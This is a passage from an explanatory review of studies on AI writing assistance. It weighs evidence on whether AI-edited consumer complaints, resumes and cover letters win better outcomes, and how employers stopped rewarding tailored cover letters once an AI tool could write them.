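A later survey would help to separate these possibilities, but none of these studies measured attitudes days or weeks after the writing. The second 2026 experiment included an interval of weeks, but it came before the task. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reported that Jakesch's team was looking into how long the effect lasts, and according to Dolan this was still unclear three years later. Follow-up surveys of people persuaded in conversation with a chatbot cannot settle the question, because those people did not write the arguments themselves.

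Claims about elections go well beyond the data. Naaman told Science News that changing an election's outcome would take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania, but the experiments measured opinions minutes after people wrote a single essay. A shift of half a point might fade long before a vote. With regular use, the shift could instead grow, or people could learn to ignore the suggestions. To find out, researchers would need to follow people who write with the same assistant for months.

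## Do AI-assisted complaints and appeals get better results?

In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) studied how companies responded to complaints submitted to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US government agency. A consumer describes a problem in writing, such as a disputed fee or an error on a credit report, and the CFPB forwards the complaint to the company. The company has up to 60 days to give its final reply, and it reports whether it paid money, gave non-monetary relief such as correcting a record, or only explained its position.

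The researchers analysed 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024 and counted either kind of relief as a success. They could include only complaints whose writers had agreed to publish the text.

### Who used AI, and how they fared

An AI detector gave each complaint a score from 0 to 100. Shin and colleagues classified complaints scoring at least 99 as likely AI and those scoring 5 or less as likely human. The share of complaints classified as likely AI was close to zero before ChatGPT's release and reached 9.8% in March 2024.

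The true share was probably higher, because the cutoff is strict. A preprint also titled *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2025) describes a test in which ChatGPT edited 100 complaints that predated its release. At least a quarter of the edited versions scored below 99.

AI use rose first in areas where more people speak a language other than English at home. The researchers sorted zip codes into five groups by this share, which averaged about 4% in the lowest group and 60% in the highest. Early growth was mostly in the top two groups, but by 2024 use was similar in all five. Language barriers may explain the early lead, although many people who speak another language at home also write fluent English. Detectors sometimes mistake non-native writers' text for AI writing, but detected AI use was near zero before ChatGPT, which suggests that such errors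 did not create the pattern.

After ChatGPT's release, companies gave relief in 49.3% of likely-AI cases and 39.9% of likely-human ones, a gap of 9.4 pp.

### Separating the tool from its users

People who used AI may have had stronger cases or complained about problems that companies readily fix. To separate the effect of AI from these differences, Shin and colleagues used two instrumental variables, both measured by zip code before ChatGPT existed. One was the share of households with Internet access, which makes AI easier to use. The other was the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home, for whom help with writing may be more valuable.

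The method has three steps:

1. A first model predicts the chance that each complaint is likely AI. It uses the two instruments, the month, the state, the financial product, the type of problem, and local income, education, employment and number of households.
2. The researchers calculate a residual, which is the gap between the prediction and what happened, scaled by how uncertain the prediction was. An AI-written complaint from a place where the model expected little AI use has a large positive residual. Something the model could not observe probably led that person to use AI.
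3. A second model predicts relief from AI use, the residual and the same background factors. The residual is there to absorb the unobserved differences between users and non-users, so that the remaining association with AI use is the tool's effect.

The second model also includes a 384-number embedding of each complaint, so the researchers can compare complaints with similar content. They estimate that using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 4.9 to 8.9).

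The estimate is causal only if the instruments affect relief through AI use alone. Shin and colleagues argue that this is plausible because companies tell complaint handlers to focus on the consumer's account of the problem, and handlers are unlikely to look up language or Internet statistics for a zip code. They also tested the assumption on 624,588 complaints from January 2017 to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. If the instruments had predicted relief in that period, something other than ChatGPT use would have to explain it. Neither instrument was a statistically significant predictor.

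### Did people with weaker cases use AI?

Shin and colleagues conclude that people who were otherwise less likely to get relief were more likely to use AI. If so, the raw gap between AI users and non-users should understate the tool's effect. But the raw gap is 9.4 percentage points, larger than the estimated effect of 6.9, which at first seems to contradict their conclusion.

The raw gap also reflects differences that the researchers could observe, such as the type of problem and the month. They report the associations from their models in log-odds, where 0 means no difference. The last column below converts each figure into the change in the chance of relief for someone who would otherwise have a 40% chance.

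| Comparison | Association with AI use (log-odds) | A 40% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.381 | 49% |
| Adjusted for time, place and type of problem | 0.199 | 45% |
| Corrected with both instruments | 0.339 | 48% |

Adjusting for observable differences roughly halves the association between AI use and success, so AI users tended to file the kinds of complaints that succeed more often anyway. Correcting for unobserved differences raises the estimate again, which implies that without AI, these users would have succeeded less often than other people with similar complaints.

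The direct evidence for this is the residual's coefficient in the second model, which is −0.031. Take a complaint with a 5% predicted chance of being AI-written. Its residual is 4.6 units higher if AI did write it than if not, which lowers the log-odds of relief by 0.031 × 4.6, or 0.14. Subtracting that from 0.339 leaves about 0.20, almost exactly the uncorrected figure. (The match is partly luck, because the two models adjust for somewhat different things.)

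### How solid is the 6.9-point estimate?

The confidence interval of 4.9 to 8.9 covers only chance error within one version of the model. Other versions give very different answers.

| Version of the analysis | Estimated gain from AI use |
|---|---|
| Main published estimate | 6.9 pp |
| Published, with a compressed text embedding in both models | 7.9 pp |
| Preprint, without text embeddings | 10.3 pp |
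| Preprint, with adjustment for the company | About 4 pp (converted from log-odds) |
| Preprint, linear models with an unscaled residual | 29.6 pp |

The last version is equivalent to the textbook form of the instrumental-variable method. An effect of nearly 30 points is hard to believe, and Shin and colleagues prefer the scaled residual because AI-written complaints were rare. But the size of the estimate depends heavily on how they calculate the residual. The published log-odds are also almost identical whether the model uses Internet access (0.338), language (0.338) or both (0.339) as instruments. The researchers present this as consistency, but it could also mean that the instruments contribute little and the estimate comes mostly from the shape of the formula.

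The instruments are weak in practice. Suppose 5% of complaints in an area with few non-English speakers are AI-written. According to the first model, moving from the lowest language group to the highest would raise that share to only about 5.9%. If AI raises the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, the extra use would raise the area's overall relief rate by about 0.06 percentage points. The test on older complaints can't rule out a direct effect of that size, because its margin of error allows for a difference of half a percentage point or more between the same two groups, much larger than the effect of the extra AI use.

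The assumption could fail if people in different areas complained about different companies. ProPublica (2026) reports that relief rates for complaints about credit bureaus, the companies that compile credit reports, rose during the Biden administration to about ten times their 2020 level. The CFPB had criticised the bureaus' investigations in 2022. If people in areas with more Internet access or more non-English speakers complained more often about companies that were starting to grant relief more often, the instruments would predict relief even if AI had no effect. The test on older complaints ended in October 2022, so it could not detect a link that appeared later.

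For this reason, the model that adjusts for the company deserves more weight than it gets. It covers the 200 companies that received 95% of the complaints, and its log-odds estimate is 0.188, compared with 0.473 in the preprint's main model. The published main model adjusts for the product and the problem but not the company.

Shin and colleagues also compared areas where at least one likely-AI complaint appeared after ChatGPT's release with areas where none did. Relief rates rose by 5.7 percentage points more in the first group. AI alone can't explain a difference that large, so something else must have changed in those areas too. If 10% of the complaints there were AI-written and the rest were unaffected, each AI-written complaint would need a chance of relief 57 percentage points higher to produce that difference.

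AI may also have led people to complain who otherwise would not have. Their cases could be stronger or weaker than average, and the complaint records do not show which cases are theirs. The field data are consistent with a modest benefit from AI, but they do not establish its size or rule out that other differences explain the better results.

### The same facts, presented better

Shin and colleagues avoided these problems by running three experiments, with 1,010 participants in total. They had ChatGPT improve the presentation of real complaints without changing the facts. Participants imagined handling complaints for a company, read several, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer money. Nobody saw two versions of the same complaint.

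| Experiment | Participants | Complaints | Effect of editing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 members of the public | 20 originals, each edited for clarity, coherence or professionalism | +0.31 |
| 2 | 303 graduates who had worked in finance | The same | +0.32 |
| 3 | 406 people who had worked in finance | 50 originals, each edited for clarity at a similar length | +0.17 |

These effects are small compared with the spread of the ratings. The SD in a pilot study was about 1.9 points, so the effects amount to roughly 0.16 SD in the first two experiments and 0.09 SD in the third. They look larger compared with the gap between successful and unsuccessful complaints. The pilot participants rated 108 old complaints, half of which had won money. The successful complaints averaged 4.75 and the others 4.20. Editing therefore moved the ratings by about a third to a half of that 0.55-point gap.

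The edited complaints in the first two experiments were longer than the originals. In the third experiment, the lengths matched and the effect was smaller, which suggests that some of the earlier benefit came from length. But the third experiment also used different complaints, so the comparison is not exact.

Shin and colleagues call the benefit a "presentation effect", drawing on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion in which people who do not examine an argument closely rely on surface cues. A clear, professional letter may seem more credible than a confused one with the same facts. ChatGPT also improved several cues at once. In another pilot study, unedited complaints averaged 4.16 out of 7 for professionalism, while versions edited for clarity, coherence or professionalism all averaged about 5.9. A consumer therefore does not need to know which aspect of a complaint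 to fix.

Clearer writing can also help a reader understand the facts. A handler might miss a key date in a muddled complaint, find it in the edited version, and make a better decision because of it. The experiments show that editing raised the ratings, but not whether it did so by making the facts easier to understand or by improving surface cues.

Participants decided whether to offer money, which companies rarely do in response to real complaints. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2025), companies paid money in only 0.8% of the complaints the CFPB sent them in 2024 and gave non-monetary relief in 48%. Most of these complaints concerned credit reports, where a handler can check the company's records and any documents the consumer attached. Participants had only the text, so its style probably mattered more.

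In real complaints, AI may also have improved the content. Consumers can use it to find out which law applies, what evidence to include or which remedy to request. The researchers attribute the benefit in the field to presentation because it remained after they adjusted for the embeddings. But embeddings are an imperfect measure of content, and the estimated log-odds were 28% lower than in the preprint, which did not adjust for them. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from the complaints' content.

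### Is AI an equaliser?

Shin and colleagues describe AI as an "equalizer" that most helps people who would otherwise struggle to make their case. Their data support at most part of this claim. If the instruments are valid, the negative residual coefficient implies that people with weaker prospects were more likely to use AI. It does not show that they gained more from it, because the model estimates a single average effect for all users.

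It is still plausible that AI editing helps weaker writers most when they complain or appeal. Weaker writers gained most in several of the experiments on short documents, and someone who already writes a clear letter has less to gain from editing. To test this, researchers could have people with different levels of English write complaints, edit them all with AI and compare how much handlers' decisions improve for each group.

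Unequal Internet access also limits any equalising effect. AI use was lower where fewer households had Internet access, so AI could leave some disadvantaged people further behind. Shin and colleagues suggest that the CFPB build writing assistance into its complaint form and check whether companies treat complaints with similar facts alike. Such checks would help even people who never use AI.

### What happened after March 2024?

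Complaints to the CFPB roughly doubled each year, from about 1.66 million in 2023 to 3.19 million in 2024 and 6.64 million in 2025 (*Consumer Response Annual Report*, 2026). Complaints about credit and consumer reporting made up 88% of the 2025 total.

AI probably contributed to the rise in complaints, but nobody has measured by how much. In a June 2026 statement, the CFPB listed "AI tools" among several causes, along with influencers who encourage followers to complain and credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries on their credit reports. One person can also complain about up to four companies in a single session, and each counts as a separate complaint.

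Over the same period, the share of cases in which companies gave non-monetary relief fell from 48% in 2024 to 37% in 2025, while monetary relief stayed below 1%. Differences between the credit bureaus suggest that the decline has a cause other than companies learning to distrust polished complaints.

ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in consumers' favour in 2024 and under 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate roughly halved between the summer and October of 2025, while Equifax's showed no similar decline. In January 2025, Equifax had accepted a legally binding agreement with the CFPB to improve how it investigates disputes. Soon afterwards, the Trump administration curtailed the agency's work, including its enforcement against TransUnion. The three credit bureaus often receive complaints from the same people about the same errors. In one case, Equifax gave relief to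 a Texan who had reported a fraudulent account, but the other two did not. Pressure from the regulator explains this pattern better than a change in how consumers write.

The bureaus instead attribute the lower relief rate to the many new complaints they consider illegitimate. TransUnion says it now sends poorly documented complaints from third parties to an internal channel. Inconsistent reporting may also explain part of the change, since the CFPB found that companies had been using different definitions of non-monetary relief. Although the rate fell, the number of cases in which the three bureaus reported giving non-monetary relief rose from 1.3 million in 2024 to 2.1 million in 2025.

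These figures do not separate AI-written complaints from others, so they cannot show whether the advantage that Shin and colleagues estimated persists. They do show that a company's policy can matter far more than the quality of the writing. If a company grants relief in under 1% of cases, AI users cannot gain 6.9 percentage points there unless they receive nearly all of that relief.

### When every complaint is well written

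Companies do not have a fixed number of corrections to hand out, so in principle every consumer with a valid complaint could benefit from explaining it better. But handlers' time is limited. ProPublica reports that TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million items in 2021. If AI doubles the number of complaints by making complaining easier, handlers may spend less time on each one, including those written without AI.

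Good presentation may also help less once it is common. If handlers take a professional letter as a sign of a serious complaint, that signal may weaken as more people send such letters, as may also happen with well-tailored job applications. The benefit should last, though, if handlers respond because they understand the facts better. Each participant in the experiments read only a few complaints, so we can't tell from the results which explanation is right.

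Companies may respond to the volume of complaints by applying rules instead of reading each one more closely. They closed 9% of complaints with an administrative response in 2025, up from 3% in 2024. This response lets a company decline to act, for example because it suspects fraud or an unauthorised third party. In its *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints*, the CFPB (2025) also found near-identical replies that the credit bureaus had each used more than 1,000 times. This is evidence of standardised handling, but not necessarily of AI use.

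If companies use AI to read complaints, the effect of good writing could shrink or grow. Style would have no effect on a program that only extracts the account number and the disputed entry. A language model that judges how convincing a complaint is might reward fluent prose, or favour text that resembles its own. Companies could also use detectors to dismiss AI-written complaints. Shin and colleagues think this was unlikely during their study period, and warn that it would do the most harm to people with the weakest prospects.

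The results for complaints may not apply to other institutions. Admissions officers read an essay partly to judge its writer, so AI help can count against the applicant, as it may have in the master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied. A complaint handler mainly has to decide whether a charge or record is wrong. AI may therefore help more with an insurance appeal or benefits claim, where the facts should decide the outcome, than with a personal statement for a grant.

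## Does a writing tool help an individual job applicant?

Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, distinguish two reasons why better writing might help a job applicant. In the "clarity view", good writing makes it easier for an employer to see what the applicant can do. In the "signaling view", an employer takes clean prose as a sign of care or communication skill.

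If good writing helps applicants by making their abilities clearer to employers, a writing tool helps employers choose well. If it helps because employers take it as a signal of care, the tool makes careless applicants look careful, and employers who hire them will later be disappointed. To learn which explanation is right, researchers have to follow applicants into the job.

### The resume experiment

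Wiles and colleagues ran an experiment on a large online marketplace for freelance work. In June and July 2021, the platform randomly gave half of 480,948 new jobseekers a writing assistant. The assistant underlined likely mistakes in their profiles, which serve as resumes on the platform, and suggested corrections and better wording. Unlike ChatGPT, it could not write text on request. The main analysis covers the 194,700 people who completed a profile and got the platform's approval. The assistant did not affect how many people reached that stage.

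Resumes in the group with the assistant had 5% fewer errors per word. Within a month, employers had hired 3.34% of the jobseekers with the assistant and 3.09% of those without it, a difference of 0.25 percentage points, or 8% (95% confidence interval: 3% to 13%). These results measure the effect of having access to the assistant, since the researchers could not see who accepted its suggestions. Jobseekers with the assistant did not send more applications or ask for higher pay, so the extra hires probably came from employers' reactions to the resumes.

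Average pay among those hired was also 10% higher, at $19.01 an hour compared with $17.25. Wiles and colleagues conclude that employers hired a different mix of people, including more who charged higher rates. Freelancers name their price when they apply and rarely negotiate afterwards, so the higher average does not mean that the assistant raised any individual's pay.

Employers were about equally satisfied with both groups. Their private ratings averaged 8.56 out of 10 for workers who had the assistant and 8.63 for those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rehired about 8% of workers in each group. Wiles and colleagues take this as evidence for the clarity view.

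The ratings are weaker evidence than they appear, because employers would have hired most of these workers anyway. For every 100 hires without the assistant, there were 108 with it, so only about 8 of the 108 could be people whom better writing had oversold. If the other 100 earned the usual 8.63, the average rating of the extra 8 was:

(108 × 8.56 − 100 × 8.63) ÷ 8 = 7.7

That is almost a full point lower, or about 0.4 SD, though the estimate is very uncertain. In the paper's first version, from January 2023, van Inwegen (Wiles's name at the time), Munyikwa and Horton reported almost identical ratings for the two groups, which would imply no such gap. Given the data, the extra hires are unlikely to have been a whole SD worse, but they could have been moderately worse. The sample also had too few professional writers to show whether good prose is a useful signal in jobs that involve writing.

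Wiles and colleagues use a simple model to explain how a tool could lead to more hires without disappointing employers. Able workers can prove their ability with a good resume, but some find writing one too much trouble, and employers cannot tell these workers from less able ones. In an invented market, 50 able workers are worth $20 an hour and 50 less able ones are worth $10. If 20 able workers write good resumes, they earn $20, and the other 80 workers earn their average worth of $13.75. If a tool leads 10 more able workers to write good resumes, pay for the remaining 70 falls to $12.86. Employers still pay workers what they are worth on average, but the less able workers earn less than before.

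### The cover-letter experiment

In *Labor market signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that can write the whole application. In spring 2024 they ran a cover-letter competition for job-seeking students about to graduate from two Dutch universities. Each of the 137 participants had an hour to write a letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. Sixty-five, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) after seeing a short guide to writing prompts. The other 72 saw a guide to LinkedIn and had no access to an LLM.

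Two recruiters from the chosen company graded each application without knowing about the two groups. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to invite the applicant to an interview. Applicants with the best letters won up to €500, and recruiters could ask to contact strong candidates.

Access to ChatGPT raised the letters' overall grade by 0.22 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.45. The gain was larger among weaker letters, at 0.32 SD for the 10th percentile of grades. Students with ChatGPT therefore handed in fewer poor letters, but this comparison between the weakest letters in each group doesn't measure how much any particular student gained. Students with ChatGPT finished only about two minutes sooner, out of 57, and that difference could be due to chance.

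Their interview prospects did not measurably improve. Abbas Nejad and colleagues explain this by looking at each part of the letter. For each part, the table gives the gain from ChatGPT and how strongly the part's grade predicted the interview rating. Asterisks mark estimates that differ from zero at the 5% significance level.

| Part of the letter | Gain with ChatGPT (SD) | Link with interview rating (log-odds) |
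|---|---|---|
| Closing | +0.28* | 0.47 |
| Introduction | +0.25* | 0.29 |
| Layout and clarity | +0.16 | 0.53* |
| Motivation | +0.15 | 0.82* |
| Experience | +0.08 | 0.40 |

ChatGPT clearly improved the introduction and closing, which tend to be generic. Recruiters cared most about why the applicant wanted the job and how clear the letter was, but neither grade rose significantly, even though 73% of students requested help with the content of the motivation section. A model can describe a company, but it has no information about why an applicant wants to work there unless the applicant provides it.

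Clarity did not change overall because two effects cancelled out. ChatGPT reduced spelling and grammar errors by 39%, from 2.8 to 1.7 per 100 words. But it also made the text harder to read, with words 3% longer on average and scores on a standard readability formula 12% lower.

Both explanations are plausible, but the data do not establish either. The gains for motivation and the introduction differ by only 0.10 SD, well within the margin of error. If we take the estimates at face value and multiply each gain by its link with the interview rating, motivation contributes 0.12 and the closing 0.13, so the small gain in motivation should have helped about as much as the larger gain in the closing. The readability formula is weak evidence of whether a professional recruiter would struggle with slightly longer words, and recruiters' grades for clarity rose slightly, if at all.

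### When recruiters know about the AI

In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues tested how recruiters react to learning that an applicant used ChatGPT. The registered plan, *Cover Letter Evaluations and LLMs* (Abbas Nejad, 2024), scheduled the experiment for November 2024. The researchers hired 401 recruiters through the survey site Prolific, and each graded five of 12 letters. Students had written six of the letters with ChatGPT and six without, and each group of six contained two weak, two average and two strong letters.

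One group of recruiters received no information about AI. Another learned that some of the letters were written with ChatGPT and tried to identify them. The rest knew which ones were.

The recruiters who had to guess were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The admissions officers in Isley and colleagues' study could partly recognise AI essays, but these recruiters judged letters that students had written with varying amounts of help.

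Recruiters who knew which letters involved ChatGPT did not give those letters lower grades. But when they knew a student had written a strong letter alone, they graded it about 0.25 SD higher than recruiters who had to guess, and they were more willing to interview the applicant. Abbas Nejad and colleagues conclude that recruiters reward good writing when they can be sure it is the applicant's own.

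Suspicion of AI use may explain the result better than a reward for human writing. Recruiters who had heard nothing about AI graded the strong unaided letters only 0.09 SD lower than fully informed recruiters did, a difference that could be due to chance. The lowest grades came from recruiters who knew that some letters involved AI but not which ones, so telling recruiters which letters were unaided may simply have removed that suspicion.

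The result also depends on very few letters. Two of the strong letters were unaided and two involved ChatGPT. Even recruiters who knew nothing about AI graded the strong ChatGPT letters 0.48 SD lower, so the two pairs probably differed in other ways too. Solving this problem would require more letters rather than more recruiters.

### Why did the two experiments differ?

| | Wiles and colleagues | Abbas Nejad and colleagues |
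|---|---|---|
| Date | Summer 2021 | Spring 2024 |
| Tool | Suggested corrections | Could write the letter |
| Document | Resume of about 70 words | Cover letter of about 430 words |
| Applicants | Freelancers, over 80% from countries where English is not the native language | Students on English-taught degrees |
| Errors without the tool | 8.0 per 100 words | 2.8 per 100 words |
| Applicants analysed | 194,700 | 137 |
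| Outcome | Actual hires | Recruiters' stated likelihood of an interview |

Sample size alone could explain the different results. Without ChatGPT, 28% of the recruiters' ratings indicated a high chance of an interview. With ChatGPT, the margin of error allows for anything from about 14% to about 48%. An 8% increase, like the one on the freelance platform, would raise the 28% only to 30%. Researchers would need roughly 6,500 applicants in each group, with one rating each, to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. The Dutch experiment therefore does not contradict the earlier one, and it provides little evidence either way about whether ChatGPT helps applicants get interviews.

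Differences between the tools may still matter. A program that corrects a writer's own sentences leaves most of the content alone, while ChatGPT can replace personal details with generic ones. But a failure to fix mistakes cannot explain the Dutch result, because ChatGPT removed about 1.1 errors per 100 words, compared with roughly 0.4 for the older assistant. The students made fewer errors to begin with, and recruiters may not care whether a letter has few errors or very few.

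The drop in errors also seems too small to explain an 8% rise in hiring. A 70-word resume with 8 errors per 100 words contains five or six errors, and a 5% reduction removes about a quarter of one. In the platform's earlier data, each additional error was associated with a 1.4% lower chance of being hired, which would predict a gain of about 0.4%. The assistant may have improved the resumes in ways that an error count doesn't measure. In the version published in *Management Science*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) report that the resumes were also easier to read. The true effect on hiring could also be closer to 3%, the bottom of the confidence interval.

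Document length could matter because one garbled phrase in a 70-word resume may hide an important skill. The Dutch recruiters had a much longer letter and a separate CV, so they had more chances to find the same information.

Native language looks like a weaker explanation. On the freelance platform, the assistant reduced errors most for people outside the main English-speaking countries, but it raised their chance of being hired by 8.4%, close to the 7.4% gain for people in those countries. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference, but they do not suggest that only non-native speakers benefited.

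Employers also had little reason in 2021 to suspect that software had polished a resume, but by late 2024 the recruiters on Prolific believed that 61% of applicants used LLMs. Good writing may therefore have become a weaker signal, as the first version of the resume paper had predicted. However, the cover-letter tool on Freelancer.com still raised callbacks in 2023, when ChatGPT was already popular.

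### What would a test with a 2026 model have to show?

Abbas Nejad and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 as outdated. A newer model might interview the applicant, read the CV and turn the answers into a convincing account of why this person wants this job. A new test should check whether the motivation section improves when applicants work with such a model, and should record real invitations and job offers.

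Keeping a fair comparison group would be harder now than in 2024. Suppose half of applicants already use an LLM, and a free offer raises that to 80%. An 8% gain for users would then produce a difference of only about 2.4% between the groups, and researchers would need about 11 times as many applicants to detect it. They could avoid this by having applicants write under supervision, as the Dutch students did, and sending the letters to employers with real vacancies.

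Researchers also need to separate the effect of the text from the effect of what recruiters believe about it. *The Impact of AI-assistance on Recruitment Judgment*, a registered plan for an experiment at the University of Michigan, would have recruiters assess applicants for a research assistant job and would vary actual and perceived AI use separately. With enough letters of each kind, this design could show whether recruiters dislike AI-assisted writing itself or only the idea that an applicant used AI.

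*AI killed the cover letter* (Gioino, 2026) describes letters that AI both writes and reads. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the students' letters, it scored those written with its help 0.29 SD higher overall. It also gave them significantly higher marks for motivation, which the human recruiters did not. A test that uses only human recruiters could therefore miss a benefit at companies that screen applications with AI.

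Finally, researchers would need to follow the new employees long enough to see how they perform. If using a 2026 model gets applicants more offers and employers are just as satisfied with the additional hires, that would support the clarity view. If those hires do worse, the model has helped applicants but hurt employers.

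## What happens to hiring when many applicants use the tool?

The 8% rise in hires that Wiles and colleagues found was a gain for some jobseekers relative to others. If a tool improves every applicant's writing, that advantage can disappear, and employers may lose a way to tell applicants apart.

### Why effort makes a letter informative

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how a signal can separate able workers from less able ones if sending it is harder for the less able. In an invented market with equal numbers of both types, a job is worth $200 to an employer if an able worker does it and $120 if a less able one does. Employers cannot observe ability, but they compete for workers, so they pay what they expect the work to be worth. Writing a letter that engages with the details of the job takes time and trouble that an able worker values at $30 and a less able worker at $100,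 because the less able worker struggles to understand what the job involves.

Suppose employers pay $200 to people who send tailored letters and $120 to everyone else.

| | Able worker | Less able worker |
|---|---|---|
| Pay with a tailored letter, minus its cost | $200 − $30 = $170 | $200 − $100 = $100 |
| Pay with a generic letter | $120 | $120 |
| Better choice | Tailored | Generic |

Only able workers send tailored letters, so employers can infer ability from the letter even if nothing in it proves ability.

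Now a program writes the letter for free. Everyone sends one, so employers can infer nothing from it and pay everyone the average of $160. Able workers end up with $10 less than before and less able workers with $40 more. Even if letters are not free, some less able workers start sending tailored ones once the cost to them falls below $80, and all of them do once it falls below $40.

If employers hire everyone, the same people do the same work and nobody wastes time on letters. The tool does harm when employers have to choose between applicants. If one worker of each type applies for a single job, an employer who could have picked the able one now has to guess, and half the time gets work worth $80 less.

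### A cover-letter tool arrives on Freelancer.com

Cui and colleagues studied a real market in which tailoring cover letters suddenly became easier. On 19 April 2023, without advance notice, Freelancer.com launched a tool that wrote a cover letter from the job post and the worker's profile with one click. Workers with a Plus membership ($8.95 a month) or a higher plan could use it. Employers could not see who had access or which letters came from the tool. The data cover 5.8 million bids, each with a price and a letter, for 114,244 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023.

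The researchers measured tailoring by comparing the words in each letter with those in the job post, giving rare words more weight. The score reflects shared vocabulary, not the quality of the letter. One human-written letter that ended "Plz chat now bro!" scored 0.34 out of 1, almost as high as an AI-written letter for the same job, because it repeated the post's key terms. A longer, more polished letter scored only 0.001 because it was generic.

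The study estimated the tool's effect by comparing changes among 3,853 workers with access to it and 14,395 without. Access increased the tailoring of letters by an estimated 0.16 standard deviations, and use increased it by 1.31. The gains were largest among workers who had previously written the most generic letters.

The evidence on callbacks is much weaker. A callback here means that an employer opened a private chat with the applicant. Access to the tool raised the chance of a callback by 0.38 percentage points from a base of 7.4%, or about 5.2%, but this estimate depends heavily on the parallel trends assumption. The tailoring result would hold even if the two groups' trends diverged 38% more after the launch than they ever had before it, while a smaller divergence would overturn the callback result.

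The estimated effect of using the tool, a 3.2-point increase in the chance of a callback, also looks too large for better tailoring to explain. Judging by how callbacks varied with tailoring, a 1.31 SD increase in tailoring should have added only about 0.6 points before the launch and 0.3 points after it. Either the tool helped in some other way or the estimate is too high.

### Employers stop rewarding tailored letters

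After the launch, workers used the tool for about 17% of all letters, enough to make tailoring a weaker signal to employers. Before the launch, letters that were one standard deviation more tailored were about 0.5 percentage points more likely to get a callback. Afterwards the difference fell by 52%, to 0.24 points, and tailoring no longer predicted job offers.

Employers lost a useful clue, but tailoring had always played only a small part in callbacks. Once the researchers allowed for price, reputation and differences between workers, it explained only 0.03% of the remaining variation in callbacks before the launch and 0.01% after it.

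The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened in the first month and stayed weaker for the remaining months of data. It fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest, so applicants who still wrote their own letters also benefited less from tailoring them. Employers may have recognised some AI letters, but they also seem to have discounted tailoring in general, which makes sense if they could not tell which letters had taken effort. The improvement in the letters persisted, but it helped applicants less as employers adapted.

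Employers who had recently hired on the platform adapted more. The link fell by 51% among them, compared with 28% among other employers. Cui and colleagues suggest that experienced employers knew what applications used to look like and so noticed the change more easily.

The reward for tailoring a letter fell across the whole range of tailoring. This does not fit a mechanical explanation they also considered, that employers only cared whether a letter passed some minimum level of tailoring and AI lifted most letters above it. Further tailoring would then stop mattering even though employers had not changed their standards.

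The 52% fall comes from comparing the platform before and after the launch, without a comparison group of unaffected employers. It therefore cannot separate the effect of the platform's tool from that of GPT-4, which came out a month earlier. The data also begin after ChatGPT's release, so employers may already have been giving somewhat less weight to tailored letters.

As tailoring lost value, the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, grew 22% stronger. The link between offers and reputation did not change significantly. Part of the increase for callbacks may have arisen because workers with access to the tool had better reputations to begin with, so any extra callbacks they got from the tool would make reputation appear to matter more.

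Across the market as a whole, though, the shares of jobs that led to interviews, hires and completed work stayed stable, as did the prices workers asked for and received.

### What was a tailored letter worth?

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, followed the same platform for longer, from January 2021 to July 2024. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250.

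The researchers had an LLM, Llama 4 Maverick, compare each letter with its job post and score it 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five questions concern the particular job, such as whether the worker has read the details and understands the goal, and the other four concern relevant skills, experience, English and tone. The job-specific scores count double, but they are all set to zero if the letter is almost identical to another by the same worker. The total runs from 0 to 18. Letters averaged 5.2 before ChatGPT, while those written with the platform's tool after March 2024 averaged 11.9.

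Galdin and Silbert then used employers' choices to estimate the dollar value of the letters. Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored 1 SD higher improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less. After March 2024, it was worth $15. Over the same period, the value of a reputation 1 SD higher rose from $28 to $46. In both studies, employers gave less weight to letters and more to reputation, although the studies measured tailoring in different ways.

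Employers once had good reason to value tailored letters. Workers who spent longer between opening a job post and applying wrote more tailored letters, and Galdin and Silbert found the same pattern when they compared letters by the same person. Workers who spent longer were also more likely, if hired, to complete the job with a five-star rating. The average time was only about a minute and a half, so even a little effort was informative.

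The platform's tool reversed the first of these relationships, so among letters written with it, those that took longer scored lower. After March 2024, tailoring no longer predicted five-star work across the platform. Time spent on the letter still predicted it, but employers cannot see how long an applicant spent.

Before ChatGPT, employers paid extra for the job-specific part of the score, but the data show no clear premium for the general part. This fits the theory of costly signalling. A worker can send the same good letter to a hundred employers, so it reveals little about interest in a particular job.

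Effort may still help people who use AI. Cui and colleagues found that workers submitted over 75% of the tool's drafts within a minute. When the same worker spent an extra 3.2 minutes editing, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference compared with the average chance of 0.44%. The editing may not have caused the difference, because people probably spend longer on applications for jobs that suit them, which they are more likely to get anyway. If editing does help, the reason is probably not closer tailoring to the job post, since AI-assisted letters that workers spent longer on scored lower for tailoring.

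### Simulating a market without the signal

Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market to estimate who would get work if letters revealed nothing about ability. Each worker has an ability level and a minimum acceptable payment, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the application. More able workers find that effort easier. Employers see the price, the letter and traits such as reputation, then hire the applicant they expect to be the best value or hire nobody.

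The researchers could not observe ability or minimum payments, so they worked backwards from what people did:

1. They estimated how a worker's chance of winning a job depended on price and effort.
2. They inferred minimum payments from prices, assuming that workers chose the most profitable price. Suppose each extra dollar cuts the chance of winning by 1% of its current level. The best price is then $100 above the minimum, so someone who asked for $150 would have accepted $50.
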